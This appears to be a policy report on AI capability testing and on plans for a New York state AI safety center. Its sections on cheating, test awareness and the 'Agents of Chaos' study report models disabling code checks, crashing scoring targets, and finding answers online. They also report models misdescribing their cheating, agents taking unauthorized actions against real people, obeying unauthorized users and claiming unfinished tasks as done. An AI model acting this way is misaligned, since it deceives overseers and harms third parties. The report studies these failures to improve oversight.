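AISI's comparison with people is rougher than its comparison between models, because the 20 hours are an estimate, not a measured time for an expert on the same network. The network is also easier than a real one in some ways, because nobody defends it and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI has only a few such networks, so it considers their results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. When a model gets stuck halfway, AISI cannot tell whether the next step was too difficult or the model had lost track of a long job.

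The joint test mentioned above used the same network. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs. This proves the model can complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, which could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

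AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models and compares some of their results with those of human experts. Because AISI has run similar tests since 2023, it can show how quickly models are improving. A new center could do this in its first year only if it also ran its tests on older models.

### Scores that are too low

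Testers often underestimate a model by stopping it too early. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tasks, whereas earlier models usually got stuck. AISI later found that fixed budgets could understate ability in other fields too, including mathematics and health care. A limit that didn't affect last year's model may therefore hold back this year's, which would make progress look slower than it is.

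GLM-5.2 still matched the same models when AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 of its short tasks, with 50 million tokens for each. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Refusals can have the same effect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a test of 40 hacking tasks, each run ten times, that produced unexpectedly low scores. The researchers, who include staff of AISI and CAISSI, read some of the transcripts and found that the model had sometimes declined a step as too dangerous or given up halfway. They searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed clear cases because different models worded their refusals differently. They concluded that they needed another AI model to look for refusals, with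 people checking a sample of its judgments.

### Answers in the training data

Scores can also be too high. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. A model can then do well partly from memory. Testers call this contamination, and outsiders usually can't prove it because they can't see the training data.

CAISSI's results for GLM-5.2 show why contamination is hard to confirm or rule out. In SWE-Bench Verified, models fix real bugs in well-known public software, and anyone can look up the bugs and their fixes. In PortBench, which CAISSI wrote and keeps private, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Contamination could explain the difference between these gaps, but so could a real weakness at rewriting whole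 programs. A strong model also has little room to pull ahead on the public test, where all the models score above 70 percent.

Whatever the cause, the private test changed the conclusion. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on PortBench, CAISSI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

NIST is trying to make private test material more widely available. Its AI Technology Evaluation program gives models data that their developers haven't seen and scores them all the same way (Defense One, 2026). The program starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help with hacking or weapons tests for now.

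### Models that cheat

A model can also get a high score by finding a way around the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by the CAISSI researchers Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive, and its score is still wrong.

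Hamin and Edelman built a tool to search CAISI's old transcripts and found two kinds of cheating. Some models found the solution, for example in a walkthrough of a hacking challenge published online. Others exploited the automatic scoring. On coding tasks, some switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass. On one set of hacking tasks, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring script counted this as a success.

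That last trick produced successful results in 4.8 percent of the transcripts for those tasks. On the other tests, each kind of cheating did so in 0.3 percent or less. These figures are minimums, because the tool may have missed cases. An error of 4.8 points is larger than the standard error of most scores in CAISSI's GLM-5.2 assessment, and running more tasks does not reduce it. It also penalizes any model that does the task as intended.

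Other testers have found larger effects. NIST's *Background* to the post reports that when Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, where many tests and their answers are stored, models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

By July 2026, AISI had found cheating attempts in every model it had checked for them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. This can't be compared with CAISSI's 4.8 percent, because AISI counted attempts and CAISSI counted successes. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

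AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to check for cheating before they publish a capability score. To the best of their knowledge, no cheating has inflated a published result, but they may have missed cheating they couldn't recognize. Reading transcripts also takes time that testers may not have. Some testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get far less time with models before release.

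Cheating can be dangerous as well as misleading when the test is about hacking. In late July 2026, AISI's staff discovered that agents in a routine evaluation had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. The technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), reports 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. As far as AISI knows, none succeeded or caused harm. This happened even though AISI has more experience with these tests than almost anyone, so a new center would be wise to start its hacking tests without an internet connection and accept that they will be less realistic.

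### Models that recognize a test

Models sometimes write that they may be in an evaluation, as METR found with GPT-5. The clues can be ordinary: Dubois and colleagues mention a safety test whose error messages included the folder name "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. AISI says that in April 2026 it put an agent in an isolated environment and removed some obvious clues, but the agent still worked out the institute's name.

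This matters most for tests of behavior. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when the setting looks artificial, testers will overrate its safeguards. It can also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately does worse when a high score might have consequences for it. NAAIMES advises testers to report any signs of awareness, but points out that a model may respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them. A clean transcript is therefore only weak evidence that the model behaved as it would with ordinary users. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) examined how oversight might weaken, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

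### Inspect, and what a newcomer can reuse

The New York center does not have to write its own testing software because it can use Inspect, which AISI released as free, open-source software in April 2024. CAISI used Inspect to evaluate GLM-5.2, including for the ReAct loop and its own version of ExploitBench.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the tasks and any correct answers. A solver determines how the model works on the tasks, such as by answering once or by using tools over many steps. A scorer checks the result with a script or has another model grade it. Because the parts are separate, a tester can run an old test on a new model by changing one setting, or try the same model with better tools. Inspect works with models offered through developers' paid services and with open-weight models on the tester's own machines, and it records every message and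 tool call.

AISI and others have built several tools around Inspect. Inspect Evals, which AISI announced in November 2024, is a collection of ready-made tests. Inspect Scout searches transcripts for refusals, cheating or anything else the tester describes. A sandboxing toolkit helps keep agents away from real systems, though AISI's own incident shows that software alone is not enough to do this safely.

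AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces another addition, optstop, which can save money on repeated attempts. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, once more runs would hardly change the estimate. In AISI's trials on public tests, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the scores. It stops less readily when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for. A center that planned only a few runs of each task would save less.

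Results from different institutes are easier to compare when they use the same software, but a fault in that software may affect all of their results. Inspect does not include the most valuable part of AISI's work, the private tasks that developers have not seen. The center's researchers would have to write their own.

A state center's staff could practice first on public benchmarks and models. CTF-Archive is public, anyone can download GLM-5.2, and CAISSI has published its budget and most of its settings. If a team in Binghamton ran the same 285 challenges and got 25 percent instead of CAISSI's 39 percent, it would know its setup had a problem before it tested a model that nobody else had scored.

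## Choosing what a state center can test

Rerunning CAISSI's hacking challenges would show that a new team can measure accurately, but the results would already be public. The New York center needs its own tests, and it has to choose them without special access to models, with a share of someone else's computers, and before it has announced any full-time test staff.

### The center's research agenda

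According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, the state plans to recruit researchers in six areas: the mathematical foundations and limits of AI, formal verification, complex systems that act on their own, hardware security and privacy, understanding and aligning models, and the use of AI for science and biosecurity. Most of these are areas of long-term research.

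Work on mathematical limits is entirely research. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter can detect every harmful prompt. The theorem doesn't measure any product on sale, but it implies that a filter that has passed all its tests may still miss harmful prompts.

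Formal verification means proving that software meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. It is hard to apply to a model's behavior because nobody can write an exact specification of "harmful". It works better on the software around a model. In 2012 Greg Morrisett, now the center's interim co-director, and four colleagues published RockSalt, a checker for a browser sandbox that they had proved correct. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running untrusted code. Morrisett is still thinking about sandboxes, and the examples of the center's research in Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) include ways to stop AI agents from escaping them.

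The remaining areas mix research with testing. Researchers can already test how groups of agents behave, though good methods are scarce. Anyone with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot reveals personal details, but finding out whether a chip leaks one user's data to another can take a specialized laboratory years. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is research that may later produce tests, such as a way to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Using AI to discover drugs is not testing. Biosecurity could mean measuring whether models help people make pathogens, but the phrase "use of AI" suggests defensive tools, such as software that screens DNA orders.

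Morrisett's other example, working out how best to evaluate developers' safeguards, is research about testing. It may suit the center better than routine testing does, because professors can publish a new method.

The agenda could change as the researchers plan joint projects. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting for November 12–14, days after the launch, to prepare for these projects with partners from government and industry.

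### Safeguards of released models

Anyone with a paid account can test a released model's safeguards, so the center would not need a special building for this work. It would need patient testers, specialists who can judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm, and preferably the developer's permission, since the testing may break the company's terms.

University researchers have found important weaknesses this way. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford tested whether four commercial models would reproduce copyrighted books. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70 percent, without the researchers trying to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about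 96 percent after the researchers bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent.

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a ranking, and all four models are now old. But the finding matters to New York's publishers, and Binghamton can buy everything the researchers needed. CAISI and AISI concentrate their safeguard tests on serious security risks. The center would add more by testing for problems such as copying, fraud and harassment than by repeating those tests.

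### Open-weight models

With open-weight models, the center has as much access as any national body. It needs engineers who can run a large model, and steady use of about eight of Empire AI's chips.

Several of the Stanford researchers had first studied copying in open-weight models, where they could measure it more precisely. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues at Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing the text this way for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel.

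That is a demanding standard. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so to reach one half, the model must give each correct token a probability of about

0.5^(1/50) = 0.986,

or 98.6 percent. An early Llama model of similar size met the standard for only 4.4 percent of the book, and Llama 3.1 had memorized far less of many other books. A single average across all books would have hidden this. Because the researchers could read the probabilities directly, they didn't have to generate each passage thousands of times and count the matches. The center could use the same calculation to look for personal information that a model has memorized.

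CAISI and AISI already test the strongest new open-weight models for hacking ability within weeks of release, so the center should probably leave that to them. It could instead study what happens when New York organizations adapt these models. In 2023, researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM found that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own paperwork could weaken them without knowing it. The center could train a model the same way on invented records and run the same safeguard tests before and after.

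### Groups of interacting agents

Slashdot quotes Jeannette Wing, the other interim co-director, as wanting techniques that detect when a group of agents is about to do harm and then prevent it. To study such groups, the center would need engineers and a sealed network, and its costs would grow with the number of agents.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a test led from Northeastern University. The team gave several agents email accounts, a chat server, files and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. Across the eleven cases the paper documents, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and picked up unsafe practices from one another. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not.

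The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not repeat each situation under fixed conditions. The center could run those repeated trials next. To test a sandbox, engineers could leave a few deliberate weaknesses in it that lead only to another sealed machine, then count how often a single agent gets through and how often a group does. CAISI and AISI have mostly reported results for single agents, so even a modest study of groups would be useful.

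### Privacy and harms to consumers

Many harms to consumers come from a product working as usual. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, found that across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone.

In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers more highly. These results show why customer satisfaction is a poor test of safety, but the experiments measured attitudes and intentions over a short time, so they don't prove lasting harm.

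Studies like this need social scientists and an ethics review, which universities have. Cornell Tech, where Morrisett is dean, has specialists in algorithmic fairness and human-AI interaction, some of whom are working with Mastercard on ways to audit generative AI, according to Cornell Chronicle's *Cornell Tech Partners With Mastercard to Advance AI Governance Standards*. Jeremy Blackburn at Binghamton University studies how cyberbullying and hate speech spread online.

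State law gives the center some unusually clear requirements to test. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. A researcher with an ordinary account can check both by following a script. News 12 reported that Hochul signed further bills in October 2026, including one on the dangers of chatbots for young people.

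Pricing is a weaker choice because the software that sets prices is usually not a frontier model, and Consumer Reports and the attorney general can test it without 80 scientists. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which National Law Review lists among the state's recent consumer protection laws, took effect on November 10, 2025. The center could open shopping accounts with different histories, request the same item from each at the same moment, compare the prices, and check for the required notice.

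### AI that state agencies buy

An agency can't learn from a general benchmark whether a product gives correct advice about New York's rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup put ordinary questions to New York City's chatbot for businesses. It wrongly told them that landlords could turn away tenants who use rental assistance. To find the error, the reporters needed only a web browser and someone who knew the law.

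State agencies have similar needs. In April 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, detect fraudulent license applications and assist older adults. He found that they had too little central guidance to ensure that the systems were reliable. The center's researchers could supplement the comptroller's audits of agency controls by testing the systems themselves.

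These tests would need caseworkers to write realistic questions, lawyers to decide the correct answers, and contract terms that permit testing. The center would also need secure storage if an agency shared real records, but it could start with invented ones. A pilot would need only one agency and one product. Neither CAISI nor AISI is likely to do this work for New York.

### Technical claims in safety frameworks

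Hell Gate reports that the center's researchers will assess developers' safety frameworks. They could begin before the RAISE Act's requirements take effect, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since the start of 2026.

Statisticians can check some claims without touching a model. Suppose a framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of the hacking tasks of a certain type, and the developer uses 40 such tasks to decide. A model whose true success rate is 55 percent should get the stronger safeguards. But its score has a standard error of

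√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.079,

or 7.9 percentage points, so the model has about a one-in-five chance of solving fewer than 20 tasks and avoiding them. The center could recommend a lower threshold or more tasks.

Nonprofits such as SaferAI already grade frameworks, mostly by how complete and specific they are. The center could add the expertise to judge whether a described test would work. It could not confirm results from a developer's private tests unless the developer released enough data for someone to repeat the analysis.

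### What is out of reach at first

A state center cannot test an unreleased model until the developer agrees to share it and the center has a team ready. If the center builds a good record, it might secure one such agreement within a few years.

The center also needs the developer's cooperation to test a commercial model without its safeguards. As a partial substitute, it can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and test its knowledge. The results would not show what a stronger private model can do, and the university would then have a model that answers almost anything. Researchers should keep such a model on isolated machines and not share its weights.

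Classified cyber and weapons tests make little sense for a state center because they require security clearances and secure rooms. Even unclassified biological tests need care, since a good set of questions about making a pathogen could guide someone who wanted to make one.

The table compares the candidates for the center's first year.

| Candidate test | Access needed | Skills and facilities | Who already does it | Judgment |
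|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of released models | Paid accounts, preferably with permission | Patient testers, subject specialists | Developers, CAISSI, AISI, universities | Start now, on subjects other than weapons and hacking |
| Open-weight models | Free downloads | Engineers, about eight chips | CAISSI, AISI, universities | Start now, on memorized data and adapted models |
| Groups of agents | Open weights or paid accounts | Engineers, a sealed network | Developers, universities | Start now with small groups |
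| Privacy and consumer harms | Paid accounts or open weights | Privacy experts, social scientists, ethics review | Universities, journalists, consumer groups; AISI on persuasion | Start now |
| AI bought by state agencies | Contract terms that permit testing | Caseworkers, lawyers, engineers | Vendors; the comptroller audits agencies' controls | Pilot with one agency |
| Claims in safety frameworks | Published documents, paid accounts | Statisticians, security specialists | Nonprofits such as SaferAI | Start with existing frameworks |
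| Unreleased models | Developer's agreement | Standing test team, secure handling | CAISSI, AISI, METR, Apollo Research | Not in the first year |
| Commercial models without safeguards | Developer's agreement | Standing test team, isolated systems | CAISSI, AISI | Not in the first year |
| Classified cyber and weapons tests | Developer's agreement, federal sponsor | Cleared staff, secure rooms | CAISSI with other federal agencies; British government specialists | Leave to national bodies |

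### A first-year plan for two models

A good first project would combine several possible tests but be small enough to finish. Suppose a state benefits office is considering AI agents to answer applicants' messages. The center could test whether the agents keep applicants' information private, using one open-weight model and one commercial model that the office might buy.

Test designers write 120 scenarios about invented applicants. Each scenario gives the agents a legitimate job, such as telling an applicant which documents are missing, and a request they should refuse, such as a stranger asking for someone's medical details. In one arrangement, a single agent does all the work. In the other, three agents divide it, so that one reads the mail, another searches the files and the third writes the replies. Each model attempts every scenario five times in each arrangement, which makes

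120 scenarios × 2 arrangements × 5 repeats × 2 models = 2,400 attempts.

The agents work on a sealed network with no internet connection. Every invented file contains unique code words, so a script can catch a direct leak. The script would miss a paraphrased diagnosis, so another AI model also grades the replies and people check a sample. The researchers also record whether the agents finish the legitimate job, because an agent could avoid leaks by refusing every request.

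Two test designers would need about six and a half months at two working days per scenario. Meanwhile, two engineers would build the simulated office and practice on CAISSI's public hacking challenges. The four would cost about $1 million for the year, at $250,000 each. The center would also need a caseworker, a privacy lawyer and a statistician for a few days a month.

Computing costs much less by comparison. Each model needs 600 attempts with one agent and 600 with three, or 2,400 agent runs. The commercial model would cost about $7,700 at the $3.19 estimated earlier for a 50-step run. The center should budget perhaps twice that total, because the agents' messages to each other add to the text they read. A rented eight-chip server could run the open-weight model in about a day and a half for $1,100.

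Suppose the commercial model leaks information in 10 percent of attempts when it works alone and 24 percent when three copies share the work. With 120 scenarios, chance would rarely produce a difference that large, and the test would detect a true difference of that size about 80 percent of the time. The office would have good reason to prefer the single agent, or to limit which files each of the three copies could open.

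If neither model leaked anything, the true rate could still be as high as 3/120, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, an office that received 10,000 improper requests a year might leak information 250 times. Real attackers would also adapt their requests, which the fixed scenarios would not capture.

A difference between the models would be harder to explain because the commercial product may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. A lower leak rate for the product would not prove that its underlying model leaks less. That uncertainty would matter less to the office, which would be buying the whole product. Because the developer can change the product at any time, the engineers should run all the commercial tests within a few days and repeat some scenarios before the agency signs a contract.

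### Whether another tester is worth having

CAISI and AISI already have better access and more experience than a state center would, and good test engineers are scarce. If New York hires four of them to run hacking tests on the latest open-weight model, it may only take them from a national body that would have run the same tests sooner. This is a sound objection to a state center doing that kind of work.

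Repeating a national body's test is still worthwhile when results disagree. For example, GLM-5.2's scores on the browser-flaw tasks differed between CAISI's assessment and its later joint report with AISI. A third team could change one setting at a time to find the cause. This work is slow and suits a university, and it would help every institute that uses those tasks.

The stronger argument for a state center is that the national bodies leave many subjects aside. CAISI concentrates on national security and has no reason to check whether a benefits chatbot explains New York's rules correctly. AISI has studied persuasion and emotional reliance, but it doesn't test products for New York's government. A state center also makes it less likely that a subject will disappear from public testing because a commerce secretary loses interest in it. These arguments justify the center only if it chooses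 those subjects, and they will look rather weak if its first published result is another hacking score.

A center without early access can test a model only after its release. These tests can't replace earlier ones when a single misuse could kill many people, because a company can't recall an open-weight model and a criminal can misuse a commercial one on its first day. Later tests are still useful for problems such as flattery, bad advice and privacy leaks, which do their damage over months, and for agencies, which often buy products that have been on sale for some time. A center that has its scenarios ready could report within weeks of a release.

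AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones at hacking. If other abilities follow a similar pattern, even a late test of a commercial model gives some warning of what anyone will soon be able to download and modify.

Developers reasonably object that if 20 states set up centers and each wanted early access, a company would face 20 security reviews and 20 sets of questions in the weeks before a release, when its engineers are busiest. This is part of the industry's case for leaving frontier evaluation to the federal government. But almost all the work recommended here uses paid accounts, downloaded weights or published documents, so it requires very little work from a developer until the center finds something.

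After that, someone at the company has to read the report, reproduce the problem and decide whether to fix it. Twenty centers could send the same finding in 20 formats. New York could reduce this work by checking a developer's list of known problems before reporting a new one, and by sending the exact model version, settings and transcripts. If other states set up centers, they could divide the subjects among themselves and share their test files. A developer would then deal with one center about privacy and another about advice to the public.

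## Reporting results and staying independent

When a test finds a problem, the testers must decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. A report that a model's safeguards fail can prompt its developer to fix them, but it can also show criminals how to get past them.

### Whom to tell, and how much

Software security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They customarily tell the maker of a faulty program first, set a deadline, and publish once the maker has fixed the fault or the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a company that dislikes bad publicity has little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon allows 45.

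The custom doesn't fully suit AI models. A developer can often block one wording of a forbidden request within hours, while other wordings still work. The same trick may work on several companies' models, so testers who tell only one company may leave the others' customers exposed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a delay mainly gives businesses that use the model time to add their own filters.

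Officials can usually prepare for a problem without knowing the exact prompt that causes it. The public can learn a good deal from a partial report. Such a report might give the failure rate, the model version, the type of request and the developer's response, but withhold the working prompts and the harmful answers. Outsiders cannot repeat a test reported this way, so the testers should let a second trusted team check the full file. Testers can publish everything when a chatbot misstates rent laws, though the test questions may then end up in the next model's training data.

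### The halt in CAISSI's public reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported the original story, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo summarized it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was expected to keep testing internally. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

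That worry has some basis, since criminals could use an official ranking of models by hacking ability to choose which one to try. But developers publish much of the same information in their system cards, and the government could have withheld only the sensitive details instead of stopping whole reports.

Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its findings "to the extent possible", arguing that this helps other researchers. Budd (2026) also noted that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers. Developers might therefore have to wait to learn what the government found in their models.

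In August, five Democratic senators asked about the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked more directly about CAISI, requesting that the commerce secretary justify the blocked reports, the loss of two directors and the removal of documents about testing agreements (Khanna, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

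Khanna also complained that the center's latest assessments of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. The administration had told the center in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". He set a September 1 deadline for answers.

The center still published some research after the June instruction, although the Associated Press was reporting by November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's posts includes assessments of three Chinese models published after the instruction: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In early December the list also included a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027.

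The list has no new report devoted to an American model. The GLM-5.2 assessment included scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only for comparison. Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 report from UK AISI and CAISI referred to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

This gap seems older than the halt. The model assessments on the list from the year before June 2026 also appear to be about Chinese models, and the last joint report on an unreleased American model dates from 2024. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so most of its work was already unpublished. The June instruction may have stopped reports in preparation, or it may mostly have made an existing practice official. Leading evaluations is on the center's NIST task list, but publishing them is not required.

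The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework allows the paused public reports to resume.

### CAISSI's ties to the White House

In October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' summary of that report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. Cairncross was also one of the officials who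 told the center to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo.

On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, and NIST still presents the center as its own on its website.

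Critics quoted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Political influence could also hurt a company. Transformer attributes Collin Burns's removal in April, after four days as director, partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer, Anthropic. If CAISSI published a harsh report on an Anthropic model, many readers would suspect a political motive even if the testing was flawless.

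In support of closer ties, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders should be nearer to the people making decisions about AI. ABC News adds that the move could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. The center could use both, and its warnings about a dangerous model do little good unless someone with authority reads them.

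This argument supports briefing the White House quickly, but officials can receive a briefing without controlling what the public sees. The AP's own comparison is with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is also part of the executive branch and publishes its crash test results. Nobody has publicly shown that officials changed a CAISSI result. The evidence supports the narrower but still serious complaint that people close to the president appear to control what the center publishes and who runs it.

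### What AISI publishes and what it shares privately

In February 2024, AISI announced that it would release only a selection of its results, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. That May, it published results for five commercial models, which it identified only by color.

AISI has since named more models. Its July 2026 article on hacking gave results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and also drew on internal tests from 2025. So some results reach the public only months later, and others may never be published. AISI also publishes research papers, software and broader trend reports, and it has shown some willingness to publish embarrassing news by describing its own agents' unauthorized actions.

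Developers get the details they need to fix problems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The public account sensibly outlined AISI's work without including the working attacks. However, when the only public account comes from the developer, the developer chooses which findings to mention, and it will prefer the ones it fixed.

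AISI does not appear to have published its testing agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may only correct errors and remove secrets from a draft, or may also delay the report. Even without a formal veto, a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. AISI's parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, which gives ministers a reason to avoid disputes with them.

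### Pressures on the New York center

The New York center's launch announcement, SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), promises independent testing but sets out no rules on conflicts of interest, publication or review by developers. The center does not appear to have published any since. That is understandable for a center less than a month old, but it needs the rules before its first serious finding. If it writes them afterwards, they will look designed to help or hurt a particular company.

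The scientists work at the direction of a governor who presented the center as part of "holding big tech accountable". A report that a popular model is fairly safe would not fit that message. The state also wants AI companies to bring it jobs and money, which creates pressure in the other direction. Hell Gate put this tension in its headline. The governor appoints 15 of SUNY's 18 trustees and proposes the state budget. But she cannot transfer a Columbia professor to her office, and the scientists would keep their jobs if the center closed. In this respect they are better protected than CAISSI's staff.

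Tom Secunda, the center's lead donor, also chairs Empire AI's board. Binghamton's student newspaper, Pipe Dream, described the center as part of Empire AI from the beginning. Nobody has reported that Secunda has tried to influence a test. But Bloomberg LP, which he co-founded, trained its own language model for finance in 2023 and sells products with AI features, so a developer whose model tested poorly could call him a competitor. The university could address much of this concern by publishing the gift agreement, with a clause that gives donors no say over which models the center tests or what it reports. Secunda could also stay out of decisions about the center's computing time.

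Many of the researchers are likely to have industry ties, which are normal in computer science. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, began funding an AI research center at Columbia in 2020. Jeannette Wing was a senior executive at Microsoft Research until 2017. The center would be short of experts if it banned everyone with such ties, but it could bar researchers from testing a company that funds them or that company's direct rivals.

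CAISI's employees face a stricter rule, because federal criminal law forbids them to work on matters that affect their own finances. New York's ethics code for state employees covers professors at Binghamton but not those at Columbia or Cornell, which have their own policies. The center should therefore have one rule for everybody, covering research grants, shares, consulting fees and free computing credits. Credits should be included because a professor whose laboratory runs on a developer's credits may hesitate to criticize that developer.

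The universities themselves want partnerships, donations and jobs for their graduates. A dean negotiating a large gift might ask a professor to wait a few weeks before publishing, without threatening anyone. The center could make such delays harder by announcing each test, and the date it will publish the results, before the test begins. Journalists would then know to ask why if the date passed without a report.

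### Academic freedom and public records

SUNY's trustees promise faculty full freedom of inquiry, teaching and research within the law. In *Heim v. Daniel* (2023), a case about an economist at SUNY's Albany campus, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the scholarship of professors at public universities. But the court also let the university favor other research methods when hiring. State officials would therefore find it hard to punish a Binghamton professor for an unwelcome paper, but they could much more easily fund different research the next year.

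The constitutional protection does not bind private universities such as Columbia and Cornell, though both have policies on academic freedom. Academic freedom also does not clearly cover a test engineer without a faculty post, or a report that the center issues in its own name. The center would have to write that protection into its rules.

Academic freedom can also cause trouble if one of 80 scientists publishes a working attack before the developer has fixed the problem. The center could require everyone who joins a test to accept a short embargo. Universities often make similar agreements with research sponsors, allowing 30 to 90 days to remove confidential information but no veto over publication. A developer should get no more than that, even in exchange for early access.

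New York's Freedom of Information Law lets anyone request records from a state agency, and Binghamton counts as one. The law also covers records that others hold for an agency, which might include some of the center's files at Columbia or Cornell. A developer sharing an unreleased model would ask which of its records could be disclosed.

The law's exemptions would help. An agency can withhold trade secrets if releasing them would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and it can withhold records that could endanger someone's life or safety. A prompt that produces instructions for making a nerve agent would probably qualify, but a table of failure rates might not. Agencies can keep internal discussions private but generally have to release the statistics and facts in them. Another exemption protects examination questions that are still in use. Legislators presumably had human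 candidates in mind, so a court would have to decide whether that exemption covers questions for AI models.

The RAISE Act's separate exemption for developers' incident reports would not cover the center's own tests. A journalist could use the public records law to find out whether the governor's office had asked for changes to a report, although the state could withhold some of the correspondence as internal discussion.

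### A safeguard failure, from the center to the attorney general

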